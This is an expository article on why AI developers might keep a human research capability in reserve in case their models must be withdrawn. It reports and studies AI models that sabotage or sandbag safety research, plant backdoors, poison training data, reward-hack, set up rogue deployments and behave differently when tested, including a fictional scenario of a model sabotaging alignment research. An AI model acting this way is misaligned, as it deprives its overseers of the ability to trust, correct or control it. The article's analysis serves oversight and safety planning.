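# Keeping a human research capability in reserve in case AI assistance must be withdrawn

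## What a human research reserve is and when it would be needed

A human research reserve, or human reserve, is a group of people inside an AI developer who can carry on its research without help from AI models, together with the tools and readable code they need. The leading developers now do a large part of their research with their own models. The models write much of the code, run many of the experiments and analyse the results, while people mostly choose the problems and judge the answers. A developer would need a reserve if it could no longer trust those models, if an intruder had tampered with them or if it could not reach them. Few authors have addressed this proposal directly, and most of the evidence comes from work on related questions.

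Suppose an AI developer's monitoring staff find several experiments whose logs do not match their reported results. The company's main research model wrote the code for those experiments and ran them, and another copy of the model reviewed the code. The staff begin to suspect that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. They cannot be sure, because an ordinary bug would also explain the logs, and the company must decide who will investigate.

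The model could check itself fastest, but a clean report from it would be worth little, since a misaligned model might well produce one. Even an honest model may be a poor judge of its own work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that training by reward discourages models from pointing out faults in their own output, because doing so lowers their reward. A different model might do the job, but the alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, so the company would have no agreed way of approving it. The remaining option is people, some of whom are out of practice. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, one employee says they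 have not written any code for about five months.

The suspicion in this example is invented but not far-fetched. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents these developers used internally could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing about it, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. This conclusion concerns what agents could do and does not show that they did it.

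### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Both figures are shares of code, not of research, and Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

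Claude has also run a research project from end to end. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

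At OpenAI, agents began working more hours than people in the summer of 2026. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company believes it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that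 runs a trained model.

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a logistic curve *p*(*t*), the model's estimated chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty and that the model usually finishes much faster than the person did. The people timed are new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a freelancer than by someone who knows the project.

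In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and they found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In the same update, the models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

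Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that such horizons describe real research. Naam (2026) compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The two measurements are compatible because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas daily work in a laboratory depends on context that nobody has written down.

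The effect on the overall speed of research is harder for outsiders to establish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate for Anthropic as roughly a doubling of the rate of progress. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

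Some critics think the developers exaggerate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whose reply appears in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), objected that Anthropic's evidence mostly concerns faster software engineering under human oversight rather than AI that improves itself. He may well be right, but the objection matters much less to the case for a reserve than to forecasts of self-improvement, because a company can depend heavily on a tool that people direct at every step. If anything, Marcus's description makes a reserve look more feasible, because it implies that the people who would staff one still understand what the research is for.

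### Withdrawal and its causes

Withdrawal means the loss or deliberate removal of AI help from an organisation's research, for any reason. The organisation must then do unaided research, which uses no generative AI models but still has ordinary software and full computing power. Because the definition assumes full computing power, it excludes events such as a data centre fire, where the developer loses its experiments along with its models and a reserve of people can do little to help. The definition also assumes that the developer can switch the model off. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, notes that developers currently expect to be able to revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause, and argues that a misaligned, strongly superhuman system might leave them none of these options. A reserve is preparation for the period before developers lose those options.

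Withdrawal can have four kinds of cause. One is suspected misalignment, as in the Monday-morning case. Another is compromise, in which an attacker has altered a model, stolen its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or gained control of the systems around it. These two can be hard to tell apart at first, as when OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service in July 2026 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

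AI assistance can become unavailable because of an outage, a legal order or a supplier's refusal to serve a customer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June 2026 order in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A supplier's refusal is mainly a danger to organisations that rent their models, such as universities and smaller firms, and less so to a developer that builds its own.

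The remaining cause is deliberate pacing, in which developers or governments limit the use of AI in research to slow that research down. This differs from a pause in AI development, because a company that stops training new models can keep using its existing ones. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not propose that researchers stop using AI assistance in the meantime. Pacing leads to withdrawal only where the rules restrict the use of existing models in research.

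The table compares the causes on the points that matter for a reserve. The entries are judgements based on the nature of each cause, and individual cases will differ from them.

| Cause | Warning | Duration | Which models | Is past AI work suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected misalignment | Little or none | Open-ended, until someone can clear or replace the model | The suspect, its close relatives and perhaps models it helped to build | Yes, possibly from its first day of use |
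| Compromise by an attacker | None | Until staff trace and close the intrusion | Those the attacker could reach | Yes, from the likely date of entry |
| Outage | None | Usually short | One model or one provider's range | No |
| Legal order | From hours to months | Until a court or government lifts it | Those the order names, sometimes only for certain users | No |
| Supplier's refusal | Depends on the contract | Possibly permanent | That supplier's range | No |
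| Deliberate pacing | Probably weeks or more | Set by the rule or agreement | Those above an agreed level of capability, or all | No |

The causes differ most in the last column. After an outage or a legal order, researchers can still rely on their codebase, and their only difficulty is that work goes slowly. After a suspicion of misalignment, they cannot assume that the training code, test suites, datasets or recorded results are sound. Code review would not offer much reassurance, because at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, so a doubt about Claude would apply to both the code's author and one of its reviewers. The doubt could also extend to other models. Transformer argues that a model that helps to shape its successor may pass on its own blind spots, so the next model in the series would not necessarily be more trustworthy.

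Misalignment therefore places the heaviest demands on a reserve, with the least notice, though it may be much rarer than an outage. A developer that mostly fears outages and legal disputes needs much less, perhaps only a contract with a second supplier.

### What a reserve consists of

A reserve needs capable employees and code that they can read and change without a model to explain it. The evidence from Anthropic about such code is mildly encouraging. Its staff do not fully agree, but many believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, judged partly on whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Even if engineers could understand the code, they may not have done so, and there is far more of it to get through now that each engineer merges about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. One Anthropic employee said that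 on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

AI models are also now built into many research tools. To measure how well their agents perform, Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether a coding session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an agent that classifies outcomes. A reserve would need ways to launch experiments, monitor training runs and score results without calling a model at any point. Its researchers would also need colleagues they could ask for help. Several OpenAI teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall during 2026, and one has stopped holding them, because researchers now take such problems to agents. This makes sense while the agents work, but it removes one way people learned who knew what.

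Research judgement, meaning the ability to choose worthwhile problems and to recognise a dead end or an untrustworthy result, is the best-preserved part of human research capability. Developers say their staff still do this work, and METR's results on judgement tasks support this. But models are improving at it too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A Claude model judged both tests, so these results would also be open to question if Claude came under suspicion.

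A reserve assembled today would therefore probably be better at deciding what research to do than at carrying it out. How much this matters depends on the job. A small team investigating a suspect model might need to read the relevant logs, rerun a few experiments with code written by hand and compare the results. Keeping a full research programme going would require the whole range of research skills, at a scale that no small team could supply.

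A developer can keep these things ready in three forms. A dedicated reserve is a group whose regular job is unaided research. Its members stay in practice and write code that the suspect model has never touched, but over time they may drift away from the methods and systems the rest of the company uses. In a rotating reserve, ordinary staff take turns doing unaided research. They know the current codebase, but each person practises only now and then. A dormant reserve consists of plans, documents and lists of people, with no regular practice. It is poorly suited to the Monday-morning case but works better when the company has notice, as with an agreed slowdown, because there would be time to turn the plans into working arrangements.

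### Why human review is not a reserve

Developers already employ people to approve, correct or reject what their models produce, but a research reserve has a different job. When the model stops, there is nothing new to review, and someone has to write the code and run the experiments instead. A company could have excellent reviewers, none of whom had built a training system in years.

Human review also fails in conditions where a reserve could still function. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. To show where this may lead, Lermen assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through roughly a hundred million words a day, about a ten-thousandth of that. Lermen adds that, however many agents there are, people who see a system succeed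 repeatedly tend to stop double-checking it. His argument concerns oversight, and he does not propose a reserve. A reserve would partly avoid the problem of volume, since it would set its own, much smaller programme of work and would not have to keep pace with AI output. But if past work is suspect, somebody would still have to recheck the parts of the old code that the new work relies on.

A developer has three main options. The first is to keep a human reserve in some form, so that people can continue the most important research when no available model deserves trust. The second is to use a fallback model, meaning an older, weaker or outside AI system, because researchers with a mediocre model will achieve more than researchers with none. The third is to stop the research until the model is trustworthy or available again, or to accept the loss, because unaided work would achieve too little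 to justify preparing for it.

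## The case for keeping a reserve

Hardly anyone has argued in print for a human research reserve as such, so the case for one has to draw on what authors have written about overseeing AI and taking it out of service. It has four premises:

1. A developer may have to withdraw AI help just when it most needs research.
2. Nobody can rely on a suspect model to investigate itself or to repair its successor.
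3. A developer that has let its unaided ability lapse cannot rebuild it quickly enough.
4. Keeping that ability costs little beside what is at stake.

If all four are true, a developer should keep some form of reserve, but only if its members could achieve something useful without AI.

### Losing the model when research is urgent

If a lab suspects that its model is misaligned, it loses the model's help just as it takes on urgent work. Researchers have to find out what is wrong with the model, when the trouble began, and which datasets, tools and later models it has affected. An intrusion has much the same effect. An outage doesn't create this kind of work, and an agreed slowdown makes research less urgent if it binds competitors too. So only some withdrawals coincide with an urgent need for research, and those are probably the rarer ones.

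A sceptic can reply that developers will seldom need to withdraw a model completely. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from deploying it remained low given current safeguards. A developer that became worried about a model could start by restricting it rather than shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures such as capping the number of prompts, filtering outputs and limiting what a model may do on its own. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes many largely independent safeguards, so that a developer can catch a misaligned model early and correct course. If such measures work, researchers might be able to keep using the model under tighter limits.

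This reply weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Anthropic's judgement concerns catastrophic harm, but a false alarm could be enough to make a company stop using a model. Tighter limits also don't make what the model says about itself more believable. The best evidence would be a record of how often developers have taken models out of internal use, for how long, and whether they had another model to use instead.

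### A suspect model as its own investigator

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes several ways a misaligned model might bring about a catastrophe, and four of them bear directly on research. The model could deliberately do poor work across safety research in general, which is known as sandbagging, or sabotage particular safety projects, and either would undermine an investigation. It could also plant backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, or poison the training data for later models. These last two would undermine attempts to fix the problem, because the replacement model could inherit the fault. Anthropic thought these possibilities worth assessing, but including them in the report is not evidence that a model has done any of them.

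Developers already let models work on the tools used to evaluate them. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, discussed in the post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, staff under time pressure used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurements in this way, though the post criticizes the company for passing over the problem too quickly. A second opinion from a related model may not help much. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators of that model came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It stresses that this does not show Opus 4.8 to be unsafe.

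People don't have to trust a model to use its work. They can rerun a test it has written or read the line of code it points to. Researchers in AI control develop procedures meant to work even when the model is trying to subvert them. With good enough procedures, a company might safely use a model suspected of misalignment to help investigate itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that no one has yet demonstrated a safety case for this, which would be a structured argument that the controls make a possibly misaligned model acceptable to use.

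The objection is stronger when a suspect model reports a problem than when it reports that there is none. If the model reports a backdoor in a particular file, a person can open the file and look. If it reports that ten thousand files are clean, confirming this means searching them all, which is the job people had hoped to hand over. The company would then need either people to do the search or a fallback model that it had good reason to trust.

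Experiments could test much of the case for a reserve. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants at a frontier developer. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that can might behave well only in tests. Bodkin and colleagues describe a more direct method, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight red-teaming. An organisation instructs an AI system to subvert the organisation's research and sees whether the overseers notice. A developer could run such a trial with several groups of investigators. If those who had only the suspect model to help them found as much planted sabotage as those who worked unaided or with a different model, it would be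 wrong to assume that relying on a suspect model makes investigators worse at finding sabotage.

### How soon people could take over again

Some researchers say they are already losing touch with the work. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that people are becoming less able and less willing to take real responsibility for research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for August 2026, which show Claude leading 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Chan and colleagues warn that with less hands-on involvement, researchers could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,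 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that extended use of AI degrades the capacities that overseers need. This evidence suggests that unaided ability is slipping, but it doesn't show how long recovery would take.

Recovery might be fairly quick. Most experienced researchers learned to program and run experiments before models could do it for them, so they would be relearning these skills. Organisations have gone back to using people before. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company Klarna gave an AI assistant the work of 700 customer-service agents. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for people. Then the quality of service fell, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again.

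Klarna could hire from a large labour market of people who already knew how to deal with customers. An AI developer would need people who understood its own training systems, and almost all of them already work there. The nearest thing to a figure for rebuilding that understanding comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who consider two months a reasonable time for the remaining staff to relearn an important system after its expert has left. Two months is a suggested deadline, not a measurement. It also covers only one system, and the staff would presumably have AI to help them learn.

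Whether two months is too long depends on what the company has to decide. If it can leave a suspect model switched off and wait, a dormant reserve might be enough. If it has a week to decide whether to abandon a training run that the suspect model helped to set up, only people in practice will be useful. The premise therefore depends on how long rebuilding takes and how much delay the company can tolerate. Studies of how fast skills decay in other professions give some guidance on rebuilding time, but a drill in which a developer switched off its models and timed its own recovery would give much more.

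### What a reserve is worth beside its price

The cost of a reserve should be compared with the damage it would prevent, which depends on how likely withdrawal is and how much difference unaided researchers would make. The salaries of a few dozen researchers are trivial beside the damage from a catastrophe, but that comparison ignores both factors and would justify almost any safety measure. A developer with a fixed safety budget also has to ask whether better monitoring, outside auditors or a carefully tested fallback model would prevent more harm for the same money, and one of them may well do so. A break-even calculation would need the real cost of a reserve and a realistic estimate of what its members could get done.

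For a company in a race, slower progress may also matter more than salaries. In *No AI Fridays*, lazilyevaluated, writing as chief executive of the web-development project htmx, requires one day a week without AI coding assistants and argues that if the gains from AI are really so big, one day should be easy to give up. This is only half right, because the loss can never exceed a fifth of the week's output but grows as the models improve. If AI multiplies output by *u*, and output accumulates evenly over a five-day week, a day without AI loses (1/5)(1 − 1/*u*) of the week's output. The loss is 10% if *u* is assumed to be 2 and 18% if it is assumed to be 10, and few frontier developers would accept 18% willingly. A dedicated reserve would reduce output far less. If it took 2% of the research staff, again an assumption, and its members were no more productive than average, the company would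 lose at most about 2% of its output.

### Whether a reserve makes switching off credible

A reserve might also be valuable even if it never carried out any emergency research. An organisation that cannot work without its model has a reason to explain away evidence against the model. Staff can attribute odd logs to a bug, knowing that the alternative is to halt their own research. If some research could continue without the model, they could take the evidence more seriously.

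In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw AI models as more applications came to depend on them. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. Their concern was customers' dependence, but a developer's dependence on its own model could plausibly have the same effect.

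Much depends on how large the other losses are. Let *p* be the probability, in the managers' minds, that the model is dangerously misaligned. Let *H* be the harm to the company if it is misaligned and they carry on, *C* the commercial loss from switching it off, and *R* the value of the research they would lose. Managers who simply weigh these costs will switch off when *pH* is greater than *C* + *R*, or in other words when

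*p* > (*C* + *R*) / *H*.

A reserve reduces *R* but does not change *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 100, *C* is 2 and *R* is 8. Managers will then act once they think misalignment is 10% likely. A reserve that halves the research loss, *R*, lowers that threshold to 6%. If *C* is 20 instead, the same reserve lowers the threshold only from 28% to 24%, so managers would still carry on despite quite alarming evidence.

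A reserve therefore helps most with switching off a model that the company uses mainly internally. It helps much less with a flagship product, where withdrawal would mean lost revenue, broken contracts and customers leaving for a competitor. Even a purely internal withdrawal could become expensive if the news got out, because customers would ask why they should rely on a model that its own developer had stopped using.

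Other measures can change the terms that a reserve does not affect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest service contracts that allow for exceptional withdrawals, penalties for companies that fail to pull a dangerous model promptly, and a mutual fund to cover part of the cost, like those shipowners use to pool large losses. Penalties matter because *H* includes only the harm that falls on the company, and in a catastrophe most of the harm would fall on everyone else. On the technical side, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut down a powerful system running across many computers, and that companies are experimenting with layers of defences instead.

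For outsiders to believe that a developer could manage without its model, somebody would have to check. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, works through a similar problem for professional firms such as radiology groups and auditors. Once AI writes the reports, a client can no longer tell from a report whether the firm still has people able to catch the AI's mistakes. A firm that has kept such people can signal it by pledging to pay damages when a mistake gets through, since it expects to pay less often than a firm that has let its skills go. In Bauer's model the range of jobs over which this pledge separates the two kinds of firm has a width proportional, at best, to

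*W* + (1 + λ)*qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the amount its insurer can cover, λ is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals whether the firm has kept its skills. If the insurer never looks, *q* is zero, the second term vanishes and no amount of insurance widens the range.

The lesson about inspection applies here too, although Bauer does not discuss AI developers and a reserve is not an insurance policy. A regulator or a company's board would have little reason to trust a reserve that nobody had seen at work. An unexamined reserve might even do harm, if managers felt reassured by it and relied on the model more heavily than they otherwise would.

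### The nearest published proposals

O'Brien and colleagues made the earliest of the related proposals in 2023, for models already on the market. They group deployment corrections into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting its capabilities, restricting its uses, and shutting it down. A developer would prepare for these in advance, monitor its models, make corrections when necessary, and then restore service or retire the model. Customers with safety-critical uses would agree beforehand on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators.

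One of their invented scenarios comes close to showing why a developer might need a reserve. A model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and the developer shuts it down. The developer then declines to bring back any earlier model until it has found out whether those models could behave the same way. Its customers have to manage without the models, and so, presumably, would any of its engineers who had come to rely on them. But the framework deals with continuity for customers and makes no provision for the developer's own research.

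A later proposal, for "safe fallback" rules, would have regulators require AI service providers to build and test fallbacks before an emergency, much as hospitals must have backup power. In its main example, a provider learns that its newest model may be colluding in a cyberattack. The provider switches customers who use that model for cyberdefence to the previous one, and those customers put human security experts on call. The proposal was presented as tentative, and it didn't settle what to fall back on after several years of possibly misaligned models, when the last clearly safe one might be many generations old. A research organisation would face the same difficulty. However, the proposal is about keeping services running, with people mainly supplementing a weaker model.

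A 2026 post on petrochemical plants sets a stricter standard, under which the operator must demonstrate that a site could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, in the current week. It proposes written triggers for switching the AI off, console operators with explicit authority to do so, and a target time for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes. When the AI returns, it would at first only give advice while people ran the unit. Managers would track error rates without AI and the share of staff who had taken part in AI-off drills. In an imagined exercise on a distillation column, a junior operator realises that they have never run the column with the optimiser off and have only covered this in training slides.

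A developer could borrow most of this, including the distinction between a fallback that staff have rehearsed and one that exists only in documents. The comparison is limited, however, because a plant has automatic safety systems that can bring it to a safe state without AI, and a research group has no equivalent system for identifying which of its results are sound. A 72-hour test may also be far too short for research, where an investigation could take weeks. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for defence and aerospace, which amounts to a rotating reserve of operators rather than researchers. Operators would work without algorithmic support in standing rotations, and commanders would treat their unaided performance as a measure of readiness.

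Chin and colleagues give the most general reason for keeping a reserve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so an organisation can lose control without any AI having seized it. One of their conditions for control is requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the environment. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI may seem to gain capacity while actually losing it, as Klarna found. They recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, and having a fallback plan that preserves the necessary capacity if the organisation reduces or ends its use of AI. This advice covers AI developers, which are organisations in their sense, but they don't mention research staff or say that the fallback has to consist of people.

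Bodkin and colleagues' proposal is the one aimed directly at AI researchers. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display material but would have to supply the analysis and answers themselves. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show that they understood it. Repeated failures would bring heavier penalties. Such audits would preserve the knowledge that a reserve needs, but they would not keep people in practice at doing the work. A researcher who can explain a training system might still be unable to build or repair one quickly.

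### Side benefits in ordinary times

A reserve could also partly justify its cost while the models are working normally, by independently checking their results. Its members could take a random sample and try to reproduce the results with code they had written themselves. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to catch at least one failure, and the same arithmetic applies here. If a fraction *f* of results are faulty and the reserve checks *n* of them, the chance that at least one of those checked is faulty is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 checks if a quarter of results are faulty, and 90 if 5% are.

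Having the reserve recheck randomly chosen results would be a good way to discover widespread carelessness, but it could easily miss careful sabotage. If a model tampered with only one result in a hundred, the reserve would need to check about 230 results for a 90% chance of including a tampered one, and each check might take days. The reserve would do better to focus on the results that matter most, such as the safety tests on which a release depends.

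The other benefit is a human baseline for measuring uplift. Chan and colleagues include randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI among their proposed measures of research automation, and they note that such trials take much more effort than standard tests of AI capability. The results also become harder to interpret as people fall out of practice. Suppose researchers complete 30 tasks with AI and 10 without it, so that the uplift is a factor of 3. If their unaided skill declines until they can complete only 6, the measured uplift rises to 5, even though the AI has not improved. A group that stayed in practice would show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from people losing skill. A rotating reserve suits this purpose better than a dedicated one because the company could assign people to their unaided weeks at random, whereas volunteers for a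 permanent post without AI are unlikely to be typical of its researchers.

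## The case for falling back on other AI models

A developer that loses its best model still has others to turn to. Its previous model is probably still on its servers, a rival might sell it access to another, and it can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy and run on their own machines. If one of these is good enough, researchers who have to give up a model need a second one that they have good reason to trust and can start using the same day, rather than the practice at working without AI that a human reserve would give them.

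The argument is mostly about output. If the withdrawn model multiplies a researcher's output by *u* and the fallback model multiplies it by *v*, the fallback preserves

(*v* − 1) / (*u* − 1)

of the gain from AI. With assumed values of 4 for *u* and 3 for *v*, that is two-thirds. A researcher with no model preserves none of the gain, so the fallback produces more whenever *v* is above 1, however far it falls short of *u*. It also costs little to keep, because old weights need only storage and a second supplier charges mainly for use. And a model can read far more suspect code than people can, which matters if the withdrawn model wrote most of it.

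### How far behind a fallback would be

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The larger figure is probably the better guide to the gap in a company's internal research, since nobody can tune an outside model to a developer's unpublished problems. Epoch's comparison runs only to about May, but the best open-weight models were still some months behind in late 2026.

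METR's time horizons give a rough idea of what such a delay means. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the leader has a little under half its horizon, and a model ten months behind has about a seventh. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, METR's figure, those are roughly 12 hours and 4 hours. These estimates assume that open-weight models follow the same trend with a delay, and time horizons don't measure uplift. But even four hours is about four times the horizon of the best models in March 2025. A leading developer would lose more than these figures suggest if its internal model was well ahead of anything public, though its own previous model might then be the best fallback available.

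An older model also has a longer record. If staff have checked *n* of its tasks, chosen at random, and found no sabotage, they can be 95% confident that the rate of sabotage they would recognise is below about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean checks, the bound is about one in 10,000. It does not cover sabotage that staff would miss, or the possibility that the model will behave well only until it gets a more important job.

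### Returning to an earlier model or checkpoint

A developer can redeploy an earlier model or retrain from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Redeploying the old model provides an assistant quickly, while retraining may eventually produce a better one. A developer would probably do both, using the old model to help repair the new one.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the company's alignment researcher Sam Bowman, explains the retraining in detail. Bowman's name for the safeguards comes from the bumpers along a bowling lane, which keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. The plan works like this:

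1. The developer trains a base model, then fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. During fine-tuning, staff audit the model with many methods at once, including interpretability tools, which examine its internal workings, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit produces a warning sign, staff look for the approximate cause. They might read training logs, search the training data or run the same test on several checkpoints to see when the trouble began.
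4. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem, and train again.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change the plan.
6. They deploy the model gradually and monitor it, returning to the investigation if new signs appear.

The fix might be as simple as redesigning a reward or removing a batch of badly labelled data. In one limited example from Bowman, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic partially corrected this by adjusting the fine-tuning.

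All this takes skilled people to interpret ambiguous evidence, design small experiments and decide how far back to go. Bowman also wants a red team that builds deliberately misaligned models to test whether the audits catch them. He does not say how much of this work people would do without AI. But his plan is meant to make automated researchers trustworthy before developers rely on them, so the model under suspicion cannot do the investigation. In 2025 people could still have done most of the work themselves. A company that now gives such work to agents would need a fallback model or people who have kept up their research skills, so the plan creates work for a reserve even though it also reduces the need for one.

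Repeated attempts also make a clean audit less reassuring. Let *a* be the chance that a round of training produces a misaligned model, and *m* the chance that such a model passes every audit. If sound models always pass, the chance that a model which has passed is nevertheless misaligned is

*am* / (*am* + 1 − *a*).

If *m* is 5%, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned when *a* is 50%, and a 31% chance when *a* is 90%. A run of failures suggests that *a* is high, so a pass at the tenth attempt should give less confidence than a pass at the first. Bowman thinks a full set of excellent audits could plausibly hold up for thousands of rounds, but with only two or three audits, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure. The plan covers systems of roughly human-expert ability, and Bowman expects its assumptions to start failing once models become substantially superhuman.

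*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, shows how a company might fall back on older models and then train a safer replacement. In its "slowdown" ending, the company OpenBrain suspects its best model, Agent-4, of sabotaging alignment research. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, quintupling its expertise. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, including Agent-3. It then trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

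The replacement thus preserves a little over a quarter of the gain and is still far faster than unaided work. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* reproduces the scenario's account of the labour, in which AI does all the coding and hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. These numbers are the scenario writers' guesses and are not evidence for a fallback. People are also essential in the story, because interpretability experts notice that Agent-4's explanations make no sense. If nobody at OpenBrain had known the subject well enough to ask follow-up questions, the company might have believed the explanations.

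In another piece of fiction, a mock news report about Anthropic pausing, the company stops training new models but keeps selling access to existing ones, so its researchers would still have AI help. One reader proposed a grimmer version in which Anthropic assigns three copies of an older model to watch each copy of the suspect one, then repeats part of the training with methods closer to those used for the older model. The monitoring keeps breaking down, and the retraining is inconclusive because the new model can tell when it is being tested. The two stories differ mainly in whether the fault lies in one model or in the methods that produced it.

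### Which fallback survives which cause

The table applies the same distinction to each cause of withdrawal. It assumes that the developer has prepared the fallback in advance and has enough computing power to run it.

| Cause | Developer's own older model | Rival's model | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from one training run | Usable if it predates the fault | Usable | Usable |
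| Flaw in methods or data shared by a family | Doubtful | Usable unless it shares the flaw | Usable unless it shares the flaw |
| Attack on the developer's systems | Usable from a clean offline copy | Usable from clean machines | Usable from a fresh, checked copy |
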